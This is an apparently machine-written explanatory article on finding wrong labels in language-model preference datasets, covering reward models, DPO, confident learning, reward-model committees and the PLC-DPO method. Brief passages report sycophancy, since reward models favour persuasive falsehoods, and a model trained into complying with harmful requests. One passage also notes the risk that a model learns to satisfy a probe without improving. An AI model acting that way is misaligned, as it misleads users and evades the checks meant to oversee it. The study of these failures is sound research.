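# Using model internals to flag likely rater errors in preference datasets

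## Preference labels, rater errors and what an audit does

Developers train language models partly on comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and marks one as better, and training then makes the model more likely to produce text like the marked response. The prompt, the two responses and the rater's label form a preference pair, in which the marked response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Raters are usually paid crowd-workers, but in some widely used datasets they are language models.

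Raters make mistakes, and a public dataset can hold more than 300,000 pairs, too many for anyone to reread. An audit tries to find the labels that are probably wrong, using a signal computed from a model. The developer then drops the suspect labels, reverses them, gives them less weight or sends them back to a person, and leaves the rest unchanged.

### From a label to a change in the model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, set out the standard three-step recipe. Developers fine-tune a language model on supervised examples, train a reward model to predict which output raters would prefer, and then use reinforcement learning to move the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

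A reward model gives each response a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula that also serves to rank sports teams from their results, turns two such numbers into a prediction about the label:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the formula predicts that a rater picks A 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, because only the gap matters. Some inconsistency is therefore expected. At a gap of 1, the formula predicts that 27 labels in 100 will favour the lower-scoring response, and at a gap of 5, fewer than one in 100. The formula doesn't account for misclicks, which are as likely on an obvious pair as on a close one.

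Training adjusts the scores so as to lower the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

averaged over all pairs. With the scores above and a correct label, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. Reverse the label by mistake and it becomes −log 0.27, or 1.31. The pull on the gap is one minus the probability that the model gave to the label, so the correct label pulls with a force of 0.27 and the wrong one with a force of 0.73, nearly three times as hard. Correct labels win by numbers. If a tenth of the labels on otherwise clear-cut pairs are backwards, the pulls cancel when the predicted probability reaches 0.9, which is a gap of 2.2, and the gap stops growing there.

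So wrong labels should shrink the gaps well before they change the order of the responses, and Wu (2026) found roughly this in *Aligning to Illusions*. He randomly swapped labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained reward models on the altered data. With 10% of labels swapped, the share of test pairs that the model ordered correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap halved once about 16% of labels were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and about 33% for one with 2 billion, but accuracy alone would show very little of this shrinkage.

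DPO, or direct preference optimization, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a language model's own probabilities can play the part of the score. Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives to response y after the prompt, and π_ref(y) for the same quantity in a frozen copy from before training. The loss is

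$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}})} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

where β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the copy. Take β = 0.1, and suppose the model has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The implied gap is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14 and the loss is 0.63. Had the label been the other way round, the loss would be 0.76.

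The difference grows because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, the update gives a pair more weight the more the model's implied scores disagree with its label. When those scores favor the better response by 2, a correct label has a weight of 0.12 and a wrong one 0.88. A wrong label that contradicts what the model has already learned therefore has the same effect as a correct label for something it hasn't yet learned.

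### Slips, shared mistakes and matters of taste

In one HH-RLHF example, a user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other suggestions. One response suggests board games again, while the other suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. The label favours the board games. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, class this as mislabelling, and no other explanation seems plausible. This is a typical random error, in which a slip unrelated to the content of the responses reverses the label. A second rater would probably get it right.

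Adding a second rater doesn't remove systematic errors, because the second rater may make the same mistake. Suppose a user writes that people use only a tenth of their brains. One response agrees at length and persuasively, and the other corrects the user and explains why. A rater who half-believes the myth may well choose the first. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this kind with 266 misconceptions, in which five crowd-workers without internet access judged each pair of responses. The workers usually preferred the truthful response, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above the explained correction on 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

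Confident wording may be part of the cause. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesised that readers more readily take an assertive statement as true. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats the tilt as a bias towards whatever stance the user signals, rather than towards one side of a debate. The strength of the tilt in real data is less clear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared preferred and rejected responses in three datasets and found the preferred ones only somewhat more validating on average, with many ties. The largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The pressure to flatter seems to be concentrated in some pairs, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find it pair by pair.

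Raters can also make the same errors for reasons other than shared beliefs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, and that checks on agreement between raters then miss the bias. Model raters also have systematic biases. GPT-4o graded the 378,341 pairs used to train OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found that in some of these pairs the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. After training, the model complied with some harmful requests when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Systematic errors are harder to find than slips because the auditing model may share them with the raters.

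Some pairs are contested, meaning that raters disagree but neither side has made an error. Reversing the label on such a pair replaces one reasonable opinion with another. For example, raters split over two responses to "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?", one of 356 words and the other of 53. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several raters per pair and found such splits, not counting ties and slight preferences, in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Most came from differences in length, format or technical level, or from a vague prompt. Others were about values, as when a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet and one response rejected the premise.

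An audit has trouble telling disagreements between raters apart from errors. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models give contested pairs score gaps similar to those of pairs on which everyone agrees. So when a model scores the rejected response much higher than the chosen one, the rater may have made a mistake, or raters may disagree about the pair and the model's scores may match the other group's preference.

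This also makes the real error rate hard to estimate. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and found that, on average, they scored the rejected response higher in about 25% of pairs. Yeh and colleagues used eight reward models trained elsewhere and also found little or no support for the label in a little over 25% of pairs, although all eight opposed it in only 7%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the noise in the same dataset at 39%. All of these figures probably mix errors with differences of taste, and none comes from checking labels against a known right answer. The 10% error rate used in the calculations below is an assumption.

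### Activations, probes and looser signals

A language model processes text as tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands of them, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses them to detect one property. To build a probe for falsehood, a researcher runs true and false statements through the model, records the activations and fits weights that separate the two groups.

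The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. For example, if there were only three activations, 0.5, −1 and 2, with weights 1, 0.5 and 1, the score would be 0.5 − 0.5 + 2 = 2. The logistic function converts that score into an 88% estimate that the statement is false.

For each preference pair, Xiao and Aranguri average the activations over the tokens of each response and subtract the rejected response's average from the chosen one's. The resulting vector roughly describes the direction in which training on that pair will push the model. They build a second vector from examples of the unwanted behaviour and rank every pair by how closely its vector aligns with the second.

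Two looser signals come from the model's outputs: the likelihood, which is the probability a language model gives to a response, and the score from a reward model, or the disagreement among several. The distinction between outputs and internals is less sharp than it sounds, because Rafailov and colleagues describe the usual reward model as a language model with one linear layer on top, and that layer is a sort of probe on the final activations.

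In practice, the signals differ in the data they are fitted to. A reward model fitted to raters' choices learns their shared tastes along with their judgement. A falsehood probe fitted to statements known to be true or false doesn't depend on those choices, though it can make other kinds of error. Probes fitted to preference labels fall in between, and they are more accurate at picking the better of two responses than at classifying one alone. In tests reported in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), the difference for one such probe was 5 to 15 percentage points.

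### Score, threshold, treatment

An audit starts with a score for every pair. Wang and colleagues used the gap between the two responses' rewards, averaged across their ten reward models. One pair of responses to "How do you study for a test efficiently?" scored −5.86, strongly against its label. In another pair, both responses to a request for a running routine asked what the user wanted, and the score was 0.0027, almost a tie.

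The next step is to set a threshold for flagging labels. It can be a fixed share of the data, such as the lowest-scoring 20%, or a vote. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods and tried cut-offs from 10% to 40%, as well as majority and unanimous votes among six reward models. A stricter threshold flags fewer correct labels but misses more wrong ones. It improves precision only if the score is more reliable at the extremes, which isn't guaranteed. For the preference probes just described, keeping only the confident judgements improved precision only marginally.

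The flagged pairs then need a treatment. Dropping them is the simplest. Reversing them keeps the data and bets on the detector. Softening lies between the two. In label smoothing, the developer replaces a label that counts as certain with one that counts as probable:

$$L = -(1-\alpha)\log p - \alpha \log(1-p)$$

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the label and α is the allowance for error. Other methods reduce the weight of the whole pair. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a prompt that asked for only a single number between 1 and 14. The chosen response gave the correct number but then went on to a series of unrequested problems. The method assigned that label a confidence of 0.037, so the pair had very little influence on training.

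Sending the pair to a person is the most expensive treatment, and it is less reliable than one might hope. Yeh and colleagues suggest that raters recheck a label when every reward model contradicts it. But Wu had 50 people compare responses and then, on four trials each, showed them the response they had rejected under a heading that presented it as their choice. They didn't notice in 91% of those trials, and many went on to justify the swapped response. A reviewer who is shown the old label and asked only to confirm it will probably do so. It seems safer to show both responses side by side and hide the label, although fresh raters' judgments can't be treated as ground truth either. Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time.

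### When reversing labels makes things worse

In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, 10,000 of them with wrong labels, a detector with a true positive rate of 80% flags 8,000 of the wrong labels. If its false positive rate, the share of correct labels it flags by mistake, is 10%, it also flags 9,000 of the 90,000 correct labels, so most of the labels it flags are correct. The table compares this detector with one whose false positive rate is 2%.

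| | False positive rate 10% | False positive rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels flagged | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Correct labels flagged | 9,000 | 1,800 |
| Share of flagged labels that are wrong | 47% | 82% |
| Errors after reversing every flagged label | 11,000 in 100,000 | 3,800 in 100,000 |
| Errors after dropping every flagged pair | 2,000 in 83,000 | 2,000 in 90,200 |

Reversing the labels that the first detector flags corrects 8,000 errors and introduces 9,000 new ones. The 2,000 errors that the detector missed remain, so the total number of errors rises from 10,000 to 11,000. With the second detector, the total falls to 3,800.

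The general rule takes two lines. Let q be the share of wrong labels, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. Reversal repairs a share qt of the dataset and breaks a share (1 − q)f, so it helps only when

$$qt > (1-q)f \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{qt}{qt+(1-q)f} > \frac{1}{2}$$

The fraction to the right of the arrow is the share of flagged labels that are wrong. Reversing every flagged label reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong.

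The same inequality gives t/f > (1 − q)/q. With 10% wrong labels, the detector must flag wrong labels at more than nine times the rate of correct ones. With 25% wrong labels, the required ratio falls to more than three, and the detector that did damage above would cut the errors from 25,000 to 12,500. Because error rates in real datasets are uncertain, it is also uncertain whether any flagged labels should be reversed. Careful people can estimate the share of flagged labels that are wrong without knowing q, t and f separately, by relabelling a random sample of a few hundred flagged pairs, at least for mistakes they can recognise.

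Dropping the flagged pairs works with a weaker detector. It lowers the error rate whenever t is greater than f, which is true of any detector better than chance. But it also removes 9,000 correct pairs. These are not a random sample of the correct pairs, because they are the ones the detector got wrong, and the model might have learned something from them.

In experiments, removing flagged pairs has mostly worked better than reversing their labels. When Yeh and Li used majority votes to clean PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, a held-out reward model gave the trained model an average score of 8.48 after removal and 3.18 after reversal, against 6.32 with no cleaning. They attributed the general advantage of removal partly to flagged labels that were correct. Many of the flagged pairs they inspected in another dataset also had vague prompts and poor responses, so neither order was worth teaching.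 The arithmetic above doesn't cover such pairs, or contested ones, because it assumes that every pair has a right answer. Reversal sometimes did better. With unanimous votes on HH-RLHF, for example, it scored 6.84 against 6.28 for removal. That fits the rule, since unanimous votes should flag fewer correct labels, but on PKU-SafeRLHF unanimous votes gave poor results with either treatment.

Some errors also do more harm than others, which an error count doesn't reflect. Wu swapped 30% of labels in two ways. Swapping the pairs with the widest gaps left the reward model's signal largely intact, while swapping the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. An audit whose own mistakes are mostly on close pairs could therefore do more harm than its error count suggests.

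A developer could also skip the labels and compute the reward directly from activations, for example by rewarding every response that a falsehood probe scores as true. This internal reward can cover responses that no rater compared. But throughout training, it also rewards any change that lowers the probe's falsehood score, whether or not the response becomes more truthful. An audit applies the same probe to a fixed set of responses, and only its decision about each label affects training. The question is whether an audit gives most of the benefit of an internal reward with less risk that the model learns to satisfy the probe without behaving better.

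## Finding errors where labels and model predictions disagree

The audit signal that takes the least work to obtain comes from the labels themselves. A developer trains a model to predict which response raters prefer, then looks for pairs where the label contradicts the prediction. This suits random errors, such as misclicks, because they follow no pattern the model could learn. Thousands of correct labels do share patterns, such as a preference for a list of new date ideas over a repeat of the user's own suggestion. A disagreement therefore sets one rater's label on one pair against a prediction based on many raters' judgement.

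How much a contradiction counts depends on how one-sided the pair is. Suppose raters reverse a share ρ of labels at random, and let p be the probability, judging from the text alone, that response A is better. If the label favours B, the probability that it is wrong is

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{\rho\,p}{\rho\,p + (1-\rho)(1-p)}$$

With ρ = 0.1, the label is wrong 92% of the time when p is 0.99, but only 14% of the time when p is 0.6. A mild contradiction usually means that the pair is close. Reversing the label helps more often than it hurts only when p is above 1 − ρ, which is 0.9 here.

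However, a model trained on the faulty labels estimates how often raters choose A, errors included, rather than p. When p is 0.9, raters choose A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so the model's predicted probability for A has to exceed 82% before reversing the label is worthwhile.

### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) built a general procedure on this idea in *Confident Learning*. The procedure works with any model that outputs probabilities and any dataset in which each example has one label from a fixed list, such as a set of photographs labeled by animal.

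The researchers split the data into four parts, train a model on three, predict the labels of the fourth, and rotate until each part has been held out once. They hold examples out because a large network could otherwise memorise a wrong label and then predict it.

The procedure then sets a threshold for each class. For "dog", the threshold is the average probability of "dog" across all the images labelled dog. Suppose that is 0.8, and the threshold for "fox" is 0.6. An image labelled fox with a 0.9 probability of being a dog passes the dog threshold, so it counts as a probable error. One with a 0.7 probability doesn't count, even though "dog" is the most likely class. If an image passes several thresholds, the procedure chooses the class with the highest probability, and if it passes none, the procedure leaves it out of the count. Each class has its own threshold because networks are often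 overconfident about some classes and not others.

The counts go into a table with a row for each given label and a column for each inferred label. The diagonal counts the images whose labels look right, and the other cells count the suspected errors of each kind. Northcutt and colleagues then rescale each row to match the number of images with that label, to estimate how many errors of each kind the whole dataset contains.

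In the last step, pruning, a developer can remove every image counted off the table's diagonal, where the given and inferred labels differ. Alternatively, the developer can use the table to decide how many images to remove and a ranking to choose which ones. One ranking selects the images whose given label has the lowest probability, and another selects those where the inferred label's probability exceeds the given label's by the most. A stricter rule removes only the images that both rankings select. The developer then restarts training on the remaining images, giving extra weight to the classes that lost the most.

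The procedure assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the image's true class. A leopard is more likely to be mislabelled as a jaguar than as a bathtub, but every leopard image has the same chance of each error. Under that assumption, Northcutt and colleagues prove that the table identifies all the wrong labels and no correct ones if two conditions hold. Images in each class must receive the correct label more often than any particular wrong one, and the model's errors must never move a probability across a threshold.

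The method's results are harder to interpret on real datasets. On ImageNet, a large image collection, it estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labelled "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so these disagreements are due more to overlapping classes than to careless raters. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the method's output with human judgements on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and found that the errors the method flagged did not match the ones people recognised.

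### From classes to pairs

A preference pair has no natural classes, because its label is "first" or "second" and the order of the responses may be arbitrary. If the developer shuffles the order, the two classes become interchangeable and share one threshold, the average probability that the held-out model gives to the recorded label. The table then reduces to a single number, the reversal rate. The two pruning rankings also become the same, because with only two options, a low probability for one is a high probability for the other.

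Some datasets keep the order in which raters saw the responses, and then the full table is informative. Suppose that the rescaled table for 21,000 pairs looks like this:

| | Model infers first is better | Model infers second is better |
|---|---|---|
| Rater chose first | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| Rater chose second | 500 | 9,000 |

The first response is better in 10,500 pairs, and the second is better in another 10,500. Raters wrongly chose the first response in 14% of the pairs where the second was better, but wrongly chose the second in only 5% of the pairs where the first was better. This suggests position bias, a tendency to favour the response shown first. A developer who shuffled the responses within each pair would see only the overall error rate of 9.5%. With the original order kept, the developer can see that 13% of "first" labels are wrong, compared with 5% of "second" labels, so it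 makes sense for reviewers to spend more time on the "first" labels. The comparison needs a model that scores each response separately, as a reward model does, because a model that received both responses in display order could learn the bias and predict it.

The main obstacle is the assumption about errors. For preference pairs, it means that a rater is as likely to mislabel an obvious pair as a close one, and that every pair has a right answer. If all pairs were clear-cut and a tenth of the labels were reversed, the shared threshold would be 0.82, exactly the point above which reversing a label is more likely to fix an error than to introduce one. If half the pairs were toss-ups, the average probability given to the recorded label, and so the threshold, would fall to 0.66, but the point at which reversal helps would stay at 0.82. A pair on which the model gives 70% to the unchosen response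 would then count as an error, although by the formula above its label is wrong only a quarter of the time. In a dataset with many close pairs, the standard threshold is therefore too low for reversing labels, though it may still be good enough for dropping pairs.

Wang and colleagues found the same mismatch when they tried traditional methods for noisy labels on preference data. They abandoned the methods because such methods usually ignore differences between individual examples.

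### Ensembles trained on the same labels

A 2024 alternative used the average score gap from an ensemble of ten models to estimate the strength of each preference. All ten models trained on the same HH-RLHF pairs, in different random orders. Unlike confident learning, this method doesn't use held-out predictions. The ensemble still contradicted a quarter of its training labels, so the models hadn't simply memorised them. Averaging over the ten models reduces random variation between training runs, but it can't remove a bias in the data they share.

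To check the signal, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs, then sorted the pairs by score gap into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label only 16% of the time in the group with the lowest gaps and 96% of the time in the group with the highest. Where the gap was near zero, it agreed 54% of the time, which is close to chance, as the formula above would predict. GPT-4 can be wrong too, but it wasn't trained alongside the ensemble, so the steady rise in agreement is good evidence that large negative gaps mark labels that a second judge would also reject.

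They then cut the training set into tenths by score gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth alone. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. When they reversed the labels in the two lowest tenths and trained again, accuracy improved.

This result supports reversing labels less than it appears to, because the researchers selected those pairs for having labels that ran against the pattern in the rest of the data. A model trained only on such pairs would learn the opposite pattern and fail on ordinary validation pairs. Reversing the labels would fix this whether they were mistakes or reflected a minority's considered taste. The agreement with GPT-4 is better evidence that many of them were mistakes. Training on one tenth of the data alone also gives little evidence of how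 reversing those labels would affect training on the full dataset.

Yeh and Li tested that later. They trained eight models on each dataset and tried four values for the share of pairs to flag, keeping whichever gave the best result. Even with that advantage, reversing the flagged labels lowered the trained model's average reward on three of four datasets. The reward fell from 6.00 to 5.25 on HH-RLHF and from 6.51 to 5.21 on HelpSteer2. It barely changed on UltraFeedback, whose labels came from a language model. Dropping pairs flagged this way helped a little on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, made almost no difference on HelpSteer2 and hurt on UltraFeedback.

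*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the ensemble study, uses soft labels instead of choosing between keeping and reversing the originals. Each soft label is the average gap passed through the logistic function. The pair about studying for a test, with its gap of −5.86, gets a label of 0.003, which is almost a full reversal. The pair about running routines gets 0.50, which favors neither response. Once the ensemble has scored a pair, the rater's own label no longer matters, because swapping the two responses also flips the sign of the gap and leaves the loss unchanged. The new reward model therefore learns to copy the ensemble, even where a rater was right and the majority was wrong.

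### A committee of outside models

Reward models trained on other data are less likely to have learned a dataset's errors. Yeh and colleagues ran eight such models on HH-RLHF, which they call Anthropic-HH. The models were among the highest scorers on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. All eight agreed with the label on 37% of the pairs, and between four and seven agreed with it on another 37%.

The remaining quarter of the labels, which three or fewer models supported, made up 21% of the helpfulness half of the dataset and 39% of the harmlessness half. To find out why, the researchers drew 40 pairs from each level of agreement and had three new annotators judge every pair. The annotators explained their choices and, unlike the original raters, could answer that both responses were good or both were bad.

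The researchers then categorized the reasons why three kinds of pair were unreliable. In the first kind, all eight models and most of the new annotators disagreed with the label. In the second, most annotators called both responses bad. In the third, the annotators disagreed among themselves.

| Cause | Models and annotators oppose the label | Both responses bad | Annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
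| Rater's mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question depends on personal taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both responses false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Plain mistakes explain most cases only in the first column, where eight models and a majority of people side against the label. In one such pair, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggests asking the dog, and the rejected one suggests a bed and toys. Even in this column, about a third of the cases had some other cause. The percentages are rough because the column has at most 40 pairs, but the contrast with the last column, where people disagree with each other and mistakes explain almost none of the cases, is too large to be chance.

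Yeh and colleagues reversed the labels that no model supported, dropped the weakly supported pairs from the harmlessness half of the dataset, where both responses were often bad, and kept everything else. GPT-4o judged a model trained on the cleaned data to be as good as or better than one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 test prompts. They also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% on the original test set to 83% on the cleaned dataset's test set. That comparison is hard to interpret, because removing contested or contradictory pairs makes a test set easier whether or not the model has improved.

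The later benchmark gives broader support for using committees, though not for reversing labels. When Yeh and Li dropped every pair whose label a majority of six outside models disagreed with, the trained model had the highest average reward of any method on all four datasets. They repeated the test on these datasets with eight training algorithms, and the average reward rose in 30 of the 32 combinations. With five base models, it rose in 15 of 20 combinations, including all of those on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. The five exceptions were on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2.

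The reward model used for scoring may share biases with the reward models used for cleaning. But GPT-4o, which judged the main runs separately, also rated the models trained on the cleaned data as tied or better on 65% to 77% of prompts, so shared biases probably don't explain the whole improvement. GPT-4o was worse than the committee at cleaning the data. Yeh and Li traced the difference to pairs in which both responses were harmful. A single judge has to pick one response and keeps the pair about half the time, whereas the committee's six models tend to split, which makes the pair more likely to be removed.

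### Audits of safety labels

Safety datasets often label a single text as harmful or harmless, and an audit of these datasets can compare each text's label with the labels of similar texts. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) converts texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that a network computes so that similar texts get similar lists. It assumes that a text and its nearest neighbours share the same true label, so the error rate can be estimated from how often their labels disagree. If raters reverse 10% of labels at random, two neighbours with the same true label will disagree 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, so an observed disagreement rate of 18% implies an error rate of 10%. The method also counts label patterns among three neighbours to estimate separate error rates for harmful texts marked harmless and harmless texts marked harmful. The estimated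 rate determines how many labels to flag, starting with those that fit their neighbours worst.

Across 11 datasets, the method flagged an average of 6.16% of labels. The two highest rates were in Anthropic's data, 15.11% for its harmlessness conversations and 12.36% for its red-team conversations, in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. The rate for PKU-SafeRLHF was 4.46%. People did not check all of the flagged labels, so these figures are the algorithm's estimates.

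Some of the examples are clear errors, such as an "unsafe" label on a reply that said only that there is no legal way to hack Amazon for free books. Others seem open to reasonable disagreement among moderators. For example, the method changed the label from toxic to non-toxic on a comment that called an analogy silly and flawed.

In a case study on online comments, Zhu and colleagues estimate that the ranking saved about 90% of the human effort needed to find a given number of missed toxic comments, which is the more useful result for a developer who has reviewers available. A saving that large is possible even if most flagged labels are correct, as long as errors are much more common among flagged labels than in the rest of the data.

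### PLC-DPO: auditing during training

All of these audits finish before training starts. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) instead audits labels during training, using the model that DPO is training. For each pair, it uses DPO's implied score gap, called the margin, m, which is positive when the model's scores agree with the label and negative when they contradict it.

Margins grow as training proceeds, so a raw value means different things at different times. The method keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation s of recent margins, and standardises each new one:

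$$z = \frac{m-\mu}{s}$$

Three weights then express how far to trust the label as it stands, how far to reverse it, and how far to treat the pair as a tie:

$$w_{\text{clean}} \propto a_{\text{clean}}\,e^{z/\tau_1}, \qquad w_{\text{rev}} \propto a_{\text{rev}}\,e^{-z/\tau_1}, \qquad w_{\text{tie}} \propto a_{\text{tie}}\,e^{-|z|/\tau_2}$$

The constants a are starting preferences, or priors, among the three states. The temperatures τ control how sharply the weights respond to z. The three weights add up to one.

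Take a standardised margin of −2, with equal priors and both temperatures at 1. The three terms are e^−2 = 0.135 for clean, e^2 = 7.39 for reversed and e^−2 = 0.135 for a tie. Divided by their sum, 7.66, they give:

| Standardised margin | Clean | Reversed | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With equal priors, the tie weight can never exceed the larger of the other two, whatever the temperatures.

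Each weight multiplies its own loss:

$$L = w_{\text{clean}}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big] + w_{\text{rev}}\big[-\log\sigma(-m)\big] + w_{\text{tie}}\log\big(1+e^{|m|}\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss, and the second is the same loss with the label reversed. The third is smallest when the margin is zero, so it penalizes a strong preference for either response.

Because the weights depend on the margin, training could lower the loss by shifting the weights instead of improving the responses' scores. Cho and colleagues prevent this with a stopped gradient, which treats the weights as constants during each update. But the next time the pair comes up, the method recomputes its weights from a model that the old weights helped to shape.

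The margins are mostly noise early in training, so the default recipe runs plain DPO for the first 7% of steps and then gradually phases in the correction. It also blends the corrected loss with the ordinary one, giving the corrected loss a larger share when one of the three weights dominates. Once the correction reaches full strength with the default blend settings, the pair at −2 has about 0.79 of its total weight on the reversed label and 0.20 on the original.

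Because standardising judges each margin against the average, it can make a pair look suspect merely because the model agrees with its label less strongly than usual. If the mean margin is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a pair with a margin of +0.5 has a z of −1 and a weight of 0.79 on "reversed", although the model's scores still favour the label. In a clean dataset with bell-shaped margins, about 16% of pairs would have a z of −1 or lower. This seems to happen in practice. When Cho and colleagues reversed only 5% of labels, choosing hard pairs, "reversed" was the top state for 26% of all pairs. Some of those must be errors already in the data, but probably not all.

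### How well PLC-DPO finds reversed labels

To measure how well reversed labels can be detected, Cho and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels and scored each pair by its weight on "reversed". The AUROC was 0.731. This is the probability that a randomly chosen reversed pair scores higher than a randomly chosen untouched one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect detection would give 1. The average weight was 0.473 on the reversed pairs and 0.197 on the others.

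That would be a poor basis for reversing labels outright. With 20% errors, reversal helps only if a detector flags wrong labels at more than four times the rate of correct ones, and the ratio of these two averages is 2.4. The comparison is a little unfair because the untouched pairs include natural errors and the method blends losses instead of replacing labels. Cho and colleagues warn that the weights guide training and don't prove that any label is wrong.

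Detection was much worse when they targeted hard pairs for reversal. The AUROC was 0.493 with 20% of labels reversed, which is no better than guessing. It was 0.293 with 5% reversed, which means the method tended to put less weight on "reversed" for the reversed pairs than for the untouched ones. If hard pairs are mostly close ones, the method is weakest on the errors that did the most damage in Wu's swapping experiment.

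On MultiPref, the weight on ties averaged 0.081 for pairs on which raters were unanimous, 0.090 where they split and 0.100 where most called a tie. The weight rises as it should, but the differences are too small to identify individual contested pairs.

### What it does for the trained model

The trained models nevertheless did well. Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with plain DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, base model and benchmark, where a 50% win rate would mean parity. PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons on average and 41.2% in its worst combination. The next-best method, rDPO, which also modifies the DPO loss, averaged 55.5%.

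The average combines very different results across datasets. PLC-DPO's win rate was 74% on HH-Golden, a version of HH-RLHF with improved chosen responses, and 61% on UltraFeedback, but only about 50% on two comparatively clean datasets, Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k. When the researchers reversed 30% of the labels in those two, the win rates rose to 72% and 70%. A method that repairs labels should show this pattern, although the comparison model had trained on the same corrupted labels and was itself worse.

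In ablations on the smallest model, the reversal state mattered far more than the tie state. Removing it lowered the average win rate on four benchmarks from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tie state lowered it only to 57.6%. Without the warm-up and the confidence-based blending, the method acted too early on a weak signal, and the win rate fell to 48.9%, below plain DPO.

A risk specific to this design is that it can reinforce its own mistakes. If the model wrongly comes to prefer the worse response in a pair, the margin turns negative, the method reverses the label, and the next update strengthens the mistake. Cho and colleagues checked for this. The first fifth of training contributed only 1.9% of the total correction, so the noisiest margins had little influence. If early mistakes were compounding, starting correction later should have improved detection noticeably. Extending the warm-up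 from 7% to 30% of training left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.734, and raised the average win rate on three benchmarks from 71.0% to 73.6%.

They also compared the weights with an outside reward model on 8,000 held-out pairs. The reward model disagreed with 23% of the labels, and the weight on "reversed" predicted these disagreements with an AUROC of 0.779. But the reward model is from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, as is the judge used for the main win rates. A method that reverses labels to match this family's preferences will tend to score well with that judge, so the AUROC and the win rates support each other less than they seem to.

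A smaller test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. PLC-DPO beat plain DPO on 57% of 200 prompts from one benchmark and 61% of 80 from another, so the gain doesn't depend on a single judge. On the first benchmark, ROPO, a competing method that combines filtering with a noise-aware loss, did almost exactly as well as PLC-DPO.

None of these checks covers a mistake that the model and its frozen copy both start with, a limitation Cho and colleagues acknowledge. Randomly reversed labels can't test for such a mistake, because they contradict what the model has learned from the other labels.

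## Finding errors from a model's activations

When most raters make the same mistake, a disagreement audit can flag the correct labels as errors. On the website LMArena, users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that these users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. A reward model trained on these votes learns to prefer compliance, so the labels that contradict it are the votes for refusals. Reversing those labels would make the dataset more harmful.

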